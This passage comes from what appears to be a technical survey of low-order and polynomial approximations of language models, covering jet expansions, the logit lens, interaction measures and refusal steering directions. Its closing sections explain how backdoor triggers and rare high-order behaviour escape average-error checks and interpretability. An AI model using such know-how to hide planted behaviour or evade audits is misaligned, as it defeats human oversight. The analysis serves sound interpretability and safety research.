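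A low error in one layer's expansion is poor evidence about the error when several layers are expanded together. Balogh reports that replacing any one of layers 4 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium with a linear map raises perplexity by about 2.5 percent or less. If these increases compounded, replacing all twelve layers would raise perplexity by at most 34 percent, but it rose by 246 percent. Each linear map is fitted to the activations of the intact network, which later layers no longer receive once earlier layers have been replaced. Some of the error may also be in the same direction at every layer.

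Fine-tuning the rest of the network helped a good deal. When Balogh replaced layers one at a time, with 50 training steps after each, he could replace five without raising perplexity, but replacing all twelve still raised it by 72 percent. In a longer run with four linear layers, perplexity on Wikipedia text fell 10.2 percent below the original model's. Balogh concludes that the nonlinear MLPs in those layers had been harmful, but his control does not support this for the purely linear version. Further training improved that version by 13.5 percent, while the same amount of training improved the unmodified model by 14.8 percent. Only a version that could mix the linear map with the original MLP improved more, by 17.3 percent. The purely linear version's perplexity also rose by 38.6 percent on passages from fiction, which Balogh attributes to training on Wikipedia.

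### Softmax and normalisation

In attention, the difficulty is already visible with two tokens. If their scores differ by $\Delta$, the softmax weight on the higher-scoring token is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}=\frac12+\frac\Delta4-\frac{\Delta^3}{48}+\dots$$

This series converges only for $|\Delta|<\pi$. A head that puts 99.3 percent of its weight on one token has $\Delta=5$. For that head, the first two terms give a weight of 1.75, and adding the third gives −0.85. The expansion is therefore useful for heads that spread their attention evenly but fails for heads that concentrate on one token, which are usually the heads a researcher can describe.

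With $n$ tokens, expanding around equal scores gives token $j$ a weight of

$$\frac1n\big(1+s_j-\bar s+\dots\big)$$

where $s_j$ is its score and $\bar s$ is the average score. The head multiplies this weight by a linear map of token $j$. Because $\bar s$ contains every token's score, the cubic terms already combine three different tokens: the current one, the one that the head copies, and any other that competes with it for attention. Bilinear attention needs a second layer to produce such terms.

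Normalisation has no Taylor series at zero, the most natural expansion point. Dividing a vector by its root mean square keeps its direction and discards its length, so the output does not approach a single value as the input shrinks to zero. Practical implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor, which gives a series at zero, but it converges only for tiny inputs. An expansion of a normalised layer therefore has to start from a nonzero vector, and the obvious candidates are the vectors the model itself produces.

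### How a jet expansion works

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, built a method on this idea. The $k$-jet of a function $f$ at a centre $c$ is its Taylor polynomial around $c$, cut after degree $k$:

$$J^kf(c)(y)=f(c)+f'(c)(y-c)+\dots$$

The method treats the centre as a variable too, usually the output of an earlier layer. Suppose a layer receives the sum $a+b$ from the residual stream, and a researcher wants to know what it does with each part. Write $f(a+b)$ as a weighted average of two copies of itself, then expand one copy around $a$ and the other around $b$:

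$$f(a+b)\approx w\,J^kf(a)(a+b)+(1-w)\,J^kf(b)(a+b)$$

In a network with two residual blocks, the expansion proceeds as follows:

1. The embedding gives $x_0$, and the first block adds $x_1=\gamma_1(x_0)$.
2. The second block $\gamma_2$ receives $x_0+x_1$. Expanding it around each of them splits its output into two pieces.
3. The decoder, which consists of the final normalisation and output map, now receives four vectors. Expanding it around each gives four paths from input to output: one that skips both blocks, one through each block alone, and one through both.
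4. Subtracting the four paths from the true output gives the remainder.

Each additional block doubles the number of paths. A transformer with 32 layers has 64 blocks, counting attention and MLPs separately, and so about $1.8\times10^{19}$ paths. In practice, researchers pick out a few paths and leave the rest in the remainder.

The case $f(z)=z^2$ with $a=3$, $b=1$ and equal weights shows what the paths mean. The true output is 16.

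| Order $k$ | Path centred on $a$ | Path centred on $b$ | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

At order 0, each path depends on only one of the two inputs, but the paths together miss most of the output. At order 2, the expansion is exact but no longer separates the two inputs. Each path contains half of the entire function, and the split reflects only the weights the researcher chose. Making the paths more accurate tends to make them less informative about where the output came from.

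For most networks, the remainder does not vanish as the order grows, because the distance from each centre to the actual input is the sum of all the other contributions, which is rarely small. Chen and colleagues describe jet expansions as a way of rewriting the network, not as approximations. *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU have exact first-order expansions, but the expansion's weights must then change with the input because they take over the gating. If $a$ is positive and $b$ negative, for example, all the weight goes to $a$ when their sum is positive and to $b$ when it is negative.

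These expansions also divide up a network's computation differently from the coefficient tensors of earlier sections. A jet is a polynomial only in the distance from its centre. Even at order 0, the path through the second block applies the full nonlinear function $\gamma_2$ to the embedding. Truncating a jet expansion therefore removes interactions between paths but leaves terms of every degree within each path.

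### The logit lens as an order-zero jet

A popular way to look inside a language model is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced. It applies the decoder to the residual stream after some intermediate layer, as though the later layers did not exist, and lists the tokens that come out on top. In jet terms, it expands the decoder around the intermediate state $h_\ell$ and keeps only the constant:

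$$J^0\text{Dec}(h_\ell)(h_L)=\text{Dec}(h_\ell)$$

where $h_L$ is the final state. The first-order version adds the decoder's derivative times $h_L-h_\ell$, the sum of everything the later layers contributed. A "joint" lens instead expands the decoder around the output of each block separately, to show which tokens each block favours.

Chen and colleagues applied these lenses to 100 sentences in GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and GPT-Neo 2.7B. The average cosine similarity between the expansion's scores and the model's own was mostly between 0.85 and 1. For one sentence on GPT-Neo, it was 0.993 and every top-ranked token matched. The first-order version also gave more sensible tokens than the logit lens on GPT-Neo, where the logit lens was already known to work badly.

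High similarity does not show that layer $\ell$ had determined any of the output, because the first-order lens uses the final state $h_L$. Chen and colleagues also got their closest matches by adjusting the joint lens's weights separately for each input to make the remainder small. Higher orders do not always help. For GPT-2 Large, Chen and colleagues left out the second-order lens because its similarity was low.

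### Word-pair tables without any text

A path that skips every attention block gets no information from earlier tokens, so its output depends only on the current one. Chen and colleagues use such paths that go straight from the embedding to the decoder or pass through one MLP. They run every token in the vocabulary through these paths and record the score of every possible next token. This gives a table of bigrams, or pairs of successive tokens, with about a billion entries for a vocabulary of 32,000. Adding a path through one attention head gives trigrams, though these don't account for the position of tokens in the text.

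The method works from the weights in the sense that it needs no sample of text. But the tables use order-zero jets with equal weights for all paths, so computing them amounts to running detached pieces of the model on single tokens. They don't show how those pieces interact with the rest of the model. In the later paper, Chen and colleagues expect large remainders here, because a language model does far more than predict each token from the one before. They argue that a path can still be informative if it isolates a coherent part of the computation.

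Some of their tests support this. In OLMo-7B and Llama-2-7B, the tables suggested that certain MLPs add particular word endings. Removing MLP 6 of Llama-2-7B lowered the score of "-ing" by 14.6, and removing MLP 18 lowered it by 9.7. Removing MLP 3 of OLMo-7B lowered it by only 0.58. For four attention heads in OLMo-7B's first block, the changes ranged from 0.0001 to 0.157, which is hardly evidence that the heads play a role. Removing a large MLP may also lower many scores, so the larger drops would be easier to interpret alongside figures for unrelated words.

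The tables also reflect changes from training. OLMo-7B's top bigrams were nonsense at the start, but by about 200,000 steps most were ordinary phrases such as "at least" and "its own". The top thousand kept getting closer to the final list long after the training loss had nearly levelled off. The tables of CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 trained further on code, contain programming terms such as "\*\*kwargs" that do not stand out in the original.

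### Measuring toxic knowledge

The application most relevant to safety is an index of how much toxic language a model has stored. Chen and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with Llama-2-7B-chat, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback to be helpful and inoffensive. They took a list of toxic keywords, formed bigrams from their tokens, and added up the conditional probabilities of those bigrams in each model's table.

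Chen and colleagues checked the index against behaviour with two existing tests. ToxiGen scores how toxic a model's output is. RealToxicityPrompts supplies openings for the model to continue, and a separate classifier judges the continuations. They used some of the more challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and prefixed them with increasingly explicit text.

| Measure | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat |
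|---|---|---|
| Total probability of toxic bigrams | 0.03445 | 0.03377 |
| ToxiGen score | 21.25 | 0.0 |
| Toxic continuations, no added text | 38% | 23% |
| Very mild added text | 49% | 35% |
| Medium added text | 64% | 64% |
| Explicit added text | 88% | 84% |

The tuning lowered the index by only 2 percent, although the ToxiGen results suggest that it removed toxicity entirely. The two models also behaved almost alike when the input began with medium or explicit text. Chen and colleagues conclude that the tuning hides toxic knowledge without erasing it.

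The behavioural results support that conclusion well enough, although the explicit text may have supplied some of the toxic words that the models then used. They support the index less strongly because, with only two models, an index that always stayed nearly constant would have fitted just as well. If the tuning hardly changed the embeddings and MLPs, the total for any topic would barely move, so a list of neutral words would be a natural control. The CodeLlama comparison shows that the tables can change, but after a different kind of training.

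A more basic limit is that the index uses bigram paths, which depend only on the current token, while refusing a request depends on the conversation so far. A chat model with a perfectly reliable refusal mechanism in its attention layers could therefore have exactly the same index as one with no such mechanism. The index may indicate which associations remain in the weights, but measuring how easily a user can bring them out requires tests like the ones with added text.

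### A tensor for each input

Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, include every part of the transformer and drop no terms. They manage this by letting the coefficients depend on the input. They run the model on a text and record the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation layers and, for each hidden unit, the ratio of its output to its pre-activation. With these numbers held fixed, every operation is linear. The tensors for attention $A$, the MLP $M$ and the two normalisations $L_1$ and $L_2$ combine into one tensor for the block,

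$$T=L_2(M+I)\,L_1(A+I)$$

where $I$ is the identity, which represents the residual stream. (This is for models that normalise after each part. Models that normalise before each part have a similar formula.) Multiplying the blocks gives a single linear map from all the input vectors to all the output vectors.

Together with constant terms for the biases, this map reproduces the model's output exactly on that text. For 128 tokens of width 768, the map has nearly 10 billion entries, so Atad and colleagues usually reduce it to one number for each pair of tokens.

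This exactness has a drawback, which the function $x_1x_2$ illustrates at the input $(3,4)$. Holding $x_2$ fixed gives the linear map $4x_1$, and holding $x_1$ fixed gives $3x_2$. Both equal 12 there, as does any weighted average of the two, but none is the function's derivative. The interaction between the inputs is now inside the coefficient, which would be 5 instead of 4 if $x_2$ were 5. Similarly, the tensor for one text depends on that text as well as on the weights. It shows how the model combined the parts of that text, and words absent from the text contribute nothing to it.

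Atad and colleagues offer a bound on the error when the tensor from a text $X$ is applied to a slightly different input $X+\epsilon$:

$$\|T_X(X+\epsilon)-F(X+\epsilon)\|\le\|T_X\|\,\|\epsilon\|+\|F(X+\epsilon)-F(X)\|$$

Here $F$ is the model. The last term is the whole change in the model's output, which is also the error from assuming that the output stays the same. The bound therefore can't show that the tensor predicts the effect of a change better than that assumption does. The error of a first-order Taylor expansion of a smooth model shrinks with the square of $\epsilon$.

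The experiments provide better evidence for the tensor's value. Atad and colleagues used it to rank the parts of an input by importance, masked the top-ranked ones first, and measured how far the model's final representation moved. In an image classifier, the best version of the tensor scored above 0.82, while methods that combine attention weights alone or with only some of the model's other components scored below 0.6. In the text model BERT, the tensor scored 0.158 and the other methods scored below 0.09. The results were less clear for models that generate text one token at a time, such as Pythia-1B, although the tensor always ranked first or second.

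They also tested whether a tensor computed from some texts works on others. For relations such as the one between a profession and its usual workplace, they averaged the tensors of three examples and applied the average to new examples. For most relations, this predicted Pythia-1B's own answer more often than an earlier method using derivatives. For some, including the relation between an occupation and a typical age, both methods were close to chance. Memory limited all these experiments to models of about a billion parameters and fairly short texts.

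## Which behaviours low-order terms capture

Whether a term counts as low-order depends on which quantities a researcher treats as the inputs. Take four inputs, each +1 or −1, and a network with two layers of multiplication:

$$h_1=x_1x_2,\qquad h_2=x_3x_4,\qquad y=h_1h_2$$

The output $y$ is a single term of degree 4 in the original inputs, $x_1x_2x_3x_4$. It has degree 2 in the first layer's outputs and degree 1 in the second layer's output. If a researcher drops every term above degree 2, an expansion in $h$ keeps the whole function, but an expansion in $x$ loses all of it. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (Li, Li et al., 2026) uses a larger version of this task, known as parity, to study how transformers learn to reason in steps.

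The polynomial degree of a linear residual-stream feature, measured in the token embeddings, can grow quickly with depth. After twenty blocks of bilinear attention and bilinear MLPs, it can reach $10^{20}$. In a conventional transformer, the feature isn't a polynomial in the embeddings. Finding a linear feature for refusal at layer 20 therefore doesn't show whether refusal is a low-degree function of the prompt.

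### What survives a change of variables

An invertible linear change of variables preserves the degree of a polynomial but not always its interaction order. For example, the AND gate $x_1x_2$ can be written as a difference of two squares, one in the new variable $x_1+x_2$ and the other in $x_1-x_2$. The polynomial still has degree 2, but each term now contains only one variable.

Moving the zero point preserves only the highest degree. Writing each input as $1+s_i$ turns $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ into a sum with terms of every degree from 0 to 4. The same issue comes up in experiments that delete words from a text, where a researcher can code present and absent words as 1 and 0 or as +1 and −1. Take an output that is 1 when two particular words are both present and 0 otherwise. In the first coding it is the pure interaction $x_1x_2$. In the second it is

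$$\tfrac14(1+s_1+s_2+s_1s_2)$$

and if each word is present half the time, the interaction accounts for only a third of the variance.

One measure of interaction, the rank of a table of the model's outputs, avoids this problem. In *Cut Rank of Coalitional Value Tensors Counts Cross-Cut Harsanyi Interactions*, Katar (2026) splits the words into two groups. The table has one row for each way of deleting words from the first group and one column for each way of deleting words from the second. Recoding individual words doesn't change the rank, and Katar proves that the rank is within two of the number of independent interaction patterns between the groups. For $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, split into the first two inputs and the last two, the rank is 1, and the output depends on the first pair only through the number $h_1$.

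A nonlinear layer can change both the degree and the interaction order. The claims that hold in any choice of variables are about the function itself, such as whether an input affects the output, whether two networks give the same output for every input, or what happens when a particular activation is changed.

### Low-order statistics come first in training

Some evidence that networks rely on low-order structure comes from observing, during training, how they respond to the moments of the training data. Moments are averages of products of inputs, with one factor in the product for a mean and two for a covariance.

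Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They also trained copies of the classifier on three imitations of that collection. The simplest imitation drew each class from a Gaussian that matched only the class's mean and covariance. For about 50 training steps, the copy trained on these Gaussian images recognised real photographs as well as the original did. Copies trained on the two more realistic imitations matched the original for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

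Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on altered ones. In one test, they gave images of one class the mean and covariance of another, changing each image as little as possible. After about 1,000 of 65,000 training steps, one type of classifier assigned over 40 percent of these images to the other class, where chance would give 10 percent. Later in training, the classifiers became much less sensitive to such changes, and the figure often fell below chance.

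Belrose and colleagues found a related pattern in Pythia language models. For text, the moments correspond to the frequencies of short token sequences, with token-pair frequencies corresponding to covariances. The models' loss on artificial text with realistic pair frequencies reached a low between training steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. They think the second fall reflects in-context learning, because by then the loss was lower towards the end of each text than at the start.

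These results are good evidence about early training but weaker evidence about finished networks, which depend much less on the low-order statistics. On MNIST, however, the classifiers lost little of their sensitivity to means and covariances, probably because images generated from those statistics alone are recognisable digits. Images generated the same way from CIFAR-10 look nothing like their classes, so Belrose and Rigg's close quadratic fits to a digit classifier may not carry over to harder images.

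A network can also use high-order statistics without computing a high-degree function. Refinetti and colleagues analyse a single neuron that separates two classes with a straight line. Training first sets the line using the difference between the class means, then corrects it for the covariances, and then corrects it again using fourth-order statistics, but the boundary stays straight throughout. However, if a network's loss is a polynomial of degree $k$ in its input, its average loss depends only on moments up to degree $k$, so sensitivity to higher moments is evidence of higher-degree terms.

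The parity task suggests one reason why networks learn low-order terms first. For a simplified one-layer transformer reading $m$ tokens, *Chain Of Thought Compression* shows that the training signal for a joint dependency on $r$ inputs shrinks like $m^{-r}$, and that the number of examples needed to detect it grows at least like $m^{2(r-1)}$. With 16 tokens, $m^{2(r-1)}$ is 256 for a pair and about 17 million for a group of four. Writing out intermediate steps avoids this difficulty because each step combines only two earlier values. A reasoning model's answer may therefore be a low-order function of its written steps even if it is a high-order function of the question.

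Later work extends the finding to other models. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports that image generators also learn pairwise statistics before higher-order ones. *Position* (2026) cites evidence from 2025 that language models form a subnetwork for token pairs early in training. But it also raises the possibility that networks learn frequent patterns first, and that these happen to be low-order in natural data. If so, the order of learning gives little reason to expect a rare behaviour to appear in the low-order terms.

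### Linear directions for refusal

The best-known low-order result in safety research is that adding or removing a single direction in a model's activations can change whether it refuses a request. To find such a direction, researchers usually record the activations at some layer for examples where the model refuses and examples where it complies, then subtract one average from the other. The result is linear in that layer's activations, and finding the direction requires data as well as the weights.

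Refusal depends on the whole conversation, not just on word pairs like those in the toxicity index, so it is not a simple function of the prompt. Most of the computation that recognises which requests to refuse happens in the layers below the direction, and knowing the direction does not explain how those layers do it.

Recent studies also suggest that a model can have more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found several geometrically distinct directions in three instruction-tuned models. Steering with any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper proposes that the directions combine the same underlying features in different ways, and that steering compresses these into one effective control. It makes no claim about models with 70 billion or more parameters, or about models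 without instruction tuning.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a direction from a probe trained on the model's hidden states with one from a sparse autoencoder feature. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 and indistinguishable effects on behaviour, but they changed the hidden states differently. The probe's direction moved states that would have led to wrong answers towards those of real refusals, while the feature's direction produced states dominated by the opening of a refusal. A third direction, found by optimisation, was at 50 degrees to the plane of the other two.

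A first-order expansion shows how this can happen. Let $g(h)$ be the model's tendency to refuse, as a function of the activations $h$. Adding a small multiple $\alpha$ of a direction $v$ gives

$$g(h+\alpha v)\approx g(h)+\alpha\,v\cdot\nabla g(h)$$

To first order, only the component of $v$ along the gradient matters. Two unit vectors can have the same first-order effect and a cosine similarity of 0.25, if each makes an angle of 60 degrees with the gradient and their remaining components are perpendicular. In a space of thousands of dimensions, infinitely many unit vectors make this angle with the gradient. A successful steering experiment is therefore evidence that adding $v$ changes refusal, but not that the model represents refusal along $v$.

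A single direction may also not be enough for reliable control. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) separates refusals that come from safety training from refusals in general contexts. It groups the differences in activations into several clusters and steers with the space they span, instead of using one average difference. This gave more reliable control than a single vector.

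Deception and planted behaviour are harder to study this way, because the method needs contrasting examples. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* gets some of its examples by instructing the model to behave in each of two ways. A researcher could also instruct a model to lie, but the resulting direction might not match the model's activations when it lies without being told to. If a backdoor's trigger is unknown, the researcher has no examples of the behaviour to average. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues found their planted trigger without using any photographs, but they could compare the altered network with an unaltered one.

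### How many parts of a text interact

Researchers can directly measure interaction orders in the input by deleting parts of a text and recording how the output changes. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, blanked out random selections of words or sentences and fitted polynomials in variables that record which parts remained. Each variable has only two values, so the polynomials need no squares or higher powers of it, and each term's degree equals its interaction order.

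The table gives the share of variance that the best fits explained. For film reviews, the output was the score that a small classifier gave to "positive". For HotpotQA and DROP, it was the likelihood that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model would repeat its original answer. HotpotQA questions require facts from several encyclopedia articles, and DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic.

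| Text | Single parts | Up to pairs | Up to threes | Up to fours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 84% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 68% | 90% | | |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 38% | 63% | 77% | 84% |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 45% | 59% | | |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 29% | 53% | | |

(The blank cells would have taken too much computation.) For short reviews, the model's output is close to a sum of effects from single words and pairs. Question answering is harder to approximate. On short HotpotQA texts, even including groups of four sentences leaves 16 percent of the variance unexplained, although people can answer every question from three sentences or fewer. Kang and colleagues used more than 16,000 masked versions of each text, several times the number of coefficients, so the unexplained variance probably comes from larger combinations rather than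 too little data.

Low-order terms can explain most of the variance in a model's output even when the output depends on a larger combination of inputs. Suppose an output is 1 when three particular words are all present and 0 otherwise, and each word is independently present half the time. Single-word terms explain 43 percent of the variance, and adding pairwise terms raises this to 86 percent. The three-way interaction explains only the remaining 14 percent.

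Katar measured interactions between words exactly in six models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, using all 4,096 ways of deleting words from each of 24 twelve-word sentences about sentiment. Interactions of three or more words accounted for 14 to 27 percent of the variance. In Kang and colleagues' small classifier, pairs left only 4 percent unexplained, although the models and sentences differ. Sentences with negation tended to show more interaction between their two halves, as one might expect from the negation circuit in the TinyStories model, but the difference was significant in only two of the six models, even without correcting for multiple comparisons.

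Some errors also involve higher-order interactions. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people, so nobody needs to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92 percent of the time. One of the strongest interactions behind the error involved four words: "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". A method that scored words one at a time attributed the error mainly to the word "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle.

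Longer texts have too many combinations to fit them all, so researchers rely on only a few of them being important. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reproduces models' outputs on masked texts with very little error from the largest 3 to 5 percent of interactions. For a twelve-word text, that is still 120 to 200 terms, some of which may be high-order. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) lists conditions under which a few low-order interactions dominate. One condition is that interactions among very many inputs are negligible, so the result can't rule out a behaviour that depends on such an interaction.

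In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that large interactions usually contain lower-order interactions that are also large. When they removed one member from one of the largest interactions, the remaining set was also among the largest more than 80 percent of the time. This is encouraging for anyone who starts from the low-order terms, because a large high-order interaction would leave traces there. About 200 coefficients were enough to describe how a classifier responded to reviews of several hundred words.

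However, part of this pattern comes from how the words are coded. Butler and colleagues code them as +1 or −1, which gives the three-word condition above coefficients of equal size for every single word, every pair and the triple. The same condition is a single term of degree 3 if words are coded as 1 or 0. They also measured the pattern on interactions found by SPEX, which was set to search for groups of up to about five in the original experiments. Their own method performed worse on artificial functions with isolated five-way interactions.

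The simplest behaviour in this literature is a model's response to prompts with interchangeable parts. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) varied details irrelevant to the question at the end of the prompt, such as the wording of an unrelated story. They tested 16 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and fitted one coefficient to each choice. The sum of these coefficients typically explained about 75 percent of the variance on new prompts, with a range of about 30 to 99 percent. Many choices with weak individual effects could together make one answer almost certain.

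This additivity depends on how one measures the output. Boix-Adsera and Tessler used log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. Suppose the log-odds start at −3 and three choices each add 2. The probability rises from 5 to 27 to 73 to 95 percent, so the second choice raises it about twice as much as the first or third. The model therefore has interactions when its output is measured as a probability, even though it is additive in log-odds.

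The contrast with HotpotQA suggests that low-order terms work well when parts of the input affect the output mostly independently, as irrelevant details and most words in a short review do. An answer that depends on several facts at once is much less additive. The experiments differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but they give more reason to trust a low-order account of a model's biases than one of its reasoning.

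### When a low-order reading is justified

A low-order approximation is most reliable for inputs like those used to fit it. Boix-Adsera and Tessler tested theirs beyond that range by generating prompts with increasingly extreme predicted log-odds and comparing the predictions with measurements. The predictions were often accurate far outside the original range. This was a favourable case, because every individual choice had appeared many times in the fitted data and only the combinations were new. The approximation would have no coefficient for a trigger phrase missing from that data. To find the most extreme prompts, the researchers still ran the model on the top hundred candidates in each direction instead of relying on the formula's top-ranked prompt.

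The behaviour also has to be common enough to affect the fit. Suppose a model's output normally varies with a standard deviation of 1, and a hidden behaviour raises it by 5 on one input in 10,000. This adds only about 0.0025 to the variance, so an approximation that misses the behaviour entirely can still explain 99.7 percent of the variance. A high score can therefore show that a low-order approximation captures how a model usually scores film reviews, but it gives almost no information about whether the approximation captures a behaviour planted to appear once in 10,000 inputs.

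The strongest support comes from using the approximation to choose an intervention and then carrying it out. Butler and colleagues did this with the 96 attention heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured accuracy on 120 history questions with each of 5,000 random subsets of the heads switched off. They then fitted one model with interactions between heads and one without, and used each to choose which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the heads chosen with interactions consistently gave higher accuracy. This supports using the fitted interactions to decide which heads to remove for questions of this kind. Learning what those heads do when a model refuses a request would require repeating the experiment with refusal as the output.

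## Which interactions truncation hides

When an output requires three particular words, each present half the time, terms for single words and pairs explain 86 percent of its variance. That share falls quickly if the output requires more words or the words are rarer, and some interactions contribute nothing to the low-order terms.

### Conditions with many parts

Suppose an output is 1 when $k$ particular inputs are all on and 0 otherwise, and each input is on or off with equal probability. Write $s_i=1$ for on and $s_i=-1$ for off. The output is then

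$$\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1+s_i}{2}=\frac{1}{2^k}\sum_{S}\prod_{i\in S}s_i$$

where $S$ runs over all $2^k$ subsets of the inputs, including the empty one, which gives the constant. Every term has the same coefficient and no two terms are correlated, so finding the share of variance at each order is a matter of counting. Of the $2^k-1$ terms that vary, $k$ contain a single input and $k(k-1)/2$ contain a pair. Terms up to order 2 therefore hold

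$$\frac{k+k(k-1)/2}{2^k-1}$$

of the variance.

| Inputs required | Variance in terms up to order 2 | Truncated output when all are on (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 48% | 0.50 |
| 7 | 22% | 0.23 |
| 10 | 5.4% | 0.05 |

With ten inputs, the single-input and pair terms remain, but each has a coefficient of only 1/1,024. The truncated expansion misses almost the whole effect when all ten inputs are on. Its mean squared error is still below 0.001 because all ten are on in only one of the 1,024 input combinations.

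Most words are absent from most texts, so equal probabilities make the low-order terms look better than they would on real text. Let each input be on with probability $p$, and write it as its average $p$ plus a deviation from that average. Multiplying out as before gives the share of variance at order $j$:

$$\binom kj\,\frac{(1-p)^j\,p^{\,k-j}}{1-p^k}$$

Terms up to order 2 account for only 27 percent of the variance of a condition on three words if each word appears in one text in ten, and 3 percent if each appears in one text in a hundred.

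### Parity

Parity is the product $s_1s_2\cdots s_k$, which is 1 if an even number of inputs are off and −1 otherwise. If the inputs are fair, knowing all but one of them doesn't help predict the output, because the remaining input decides its sign. The product is therefore uncorrelated with every product of fewer inputs, so for three or more inputs the best quadratic fit is zero everywhere and explains none of the variance.

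Coding the inputs as 1 and 0 does produce low-degree terms, but they are no help. If $x_i=1$ means that input $i$ is off, parity becomes

$$\prod_i(1-2x_i)=1-2\sum_i x_i+4\sum_{i<j}x_ix_j-\dots$$

With ten inputs, all of them off, the output is 1. The terms up to degree 2 add up to $1-20+180=161$.

### A neuron that rarely switches on

A ReLU neuron with output $\text{ReLU}(z-3)$, where $z$ is a standard normal variable, is active for about one input in 740. Its Taylor expansion around $z=0$ has only zero coefficients, because the neuron is off near that point.

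A least-squares fit finds a little. The linear Hermite coefficient is the probability that the neuron is active, 0.00135, and the quadratic one is the normal density at the threshold, 0.00443. The variance, which follows from the ReLU integrals in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, is 0.000203. The quadratic fit therefore explains

$$\frac{0.00135^2+0.00443^2/2}{0.000203}\approx 5.7\%$$

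of it. The next table gives the neuron an output weight of 100 and compares fits of different degrees at $z=5$, where the true output is 200.

| Degree of fit | Variance explained | Prediction at $z=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7% | 6 |
| 3 | 20% | 30 |
| 4 | 46% | 101 |
| 5 | 72% | 231 |
| 6 | 84% | 367 |

Raising the degree from 5 to 6 improves the fit on average but makes the prediction at $z=5$ much worse.

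The poor fit is easy to notice when a quadratic is fitted to this neuron alone, but a large layer can hide it. Suppose the layer has 1,000 other neurons with no bias, an output weight of 1 and independent pre-activations. A quadratic explains 96.7 percent of the variance of each of these. Together they have a variance of 340.8, and the rare neuron adds 2.0. The quadratic fit to the whole layer explains 329.7 of the total variance of 342.9, or 96.2 percent. But if $z$ reaches 5, the fit is wrong by 194, more than ten times the standard deviation of the layer's output.

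In this example the raw weights reveal more than the fitted coefficients do, because sorting the neurons by output weight would put the rare one at the top. But a trained network might spread the same behaviour over many unremarkable neurons, and then sorting would not help.

### A small coefficient of high degree

The same thing can happen without any fitting, in a network that is exactly polynomial. Suppose one of its terms is $0.01\,x_1x_2x_3x_4$, with independent standard normal inputs. The term's variance is $0.01^2 = 0.0001$. If the rest of the output has a variance of 1, dropping the term raises the FVU by 0.01 percentage points. But when each of the four inputs is 5, the term contributes $0.01\times625=6.25$, which is more than six times the output's standard deviation.

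A quadratic term with the same coefficient, $0.01\,x_1x_2$, has the same variance but contributes only 0.25 at that input. Ranking by variance therefore ranks the two terms equally, although the other term can contribute 25 times as much.

A single phrase in a prompt could push four features up at once, since the inputs to a real layer are neither independent nor normally distributed. Four independent normal variables would almost never all reach 5 together.

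### Why a good average fit gives no warning

The mean squared error of an approximant $g$ to a network $f$ is

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\big(f(x)-g(x)\big)^2$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of input $x$. Each squared error counts in proportion to how often the input occurs. On an input with probability $P$, the error can be as large as $\sqrt{\text{MSE}/P}$. Take an approximant with an FVU of 4 percent. On an input that occurs once in a million, it can be wrong by 200 standard deviations of the network's output. For inputs that the distribution never produces, the FVU sets no limit at all.

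A backdoor trigger is rare by design, and a conjunction of several conditions is rare because each added condition rules out more inputs. Both matter because of what the network does on those rare inputs, and someone who knows the trigger can supply it at will.

For functions with numerical outputs, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* that a backdoored function $f^*$ should have a mean squared difference from the original of at most some small $\epsilon$, yet differ from it by at least 1 at the trigger. A network can differ from its own truncated expansion in the same way, with the expansion as the original. A researcher who reads only the expansion may then miss the backdoor.

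Testing the fit on fresh data does not help if the data come from the same distribution. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on a random sample of applicants, but this will miss wrong answers on rare inputs. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs with probability $p$, a tester needs about $3/p$ samples. Three independent words that each appear in one text in 10,000 appear together in one text in a trillion. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues found that their planted house-number trigger barely affected a comparison of outputs on clean photographs.

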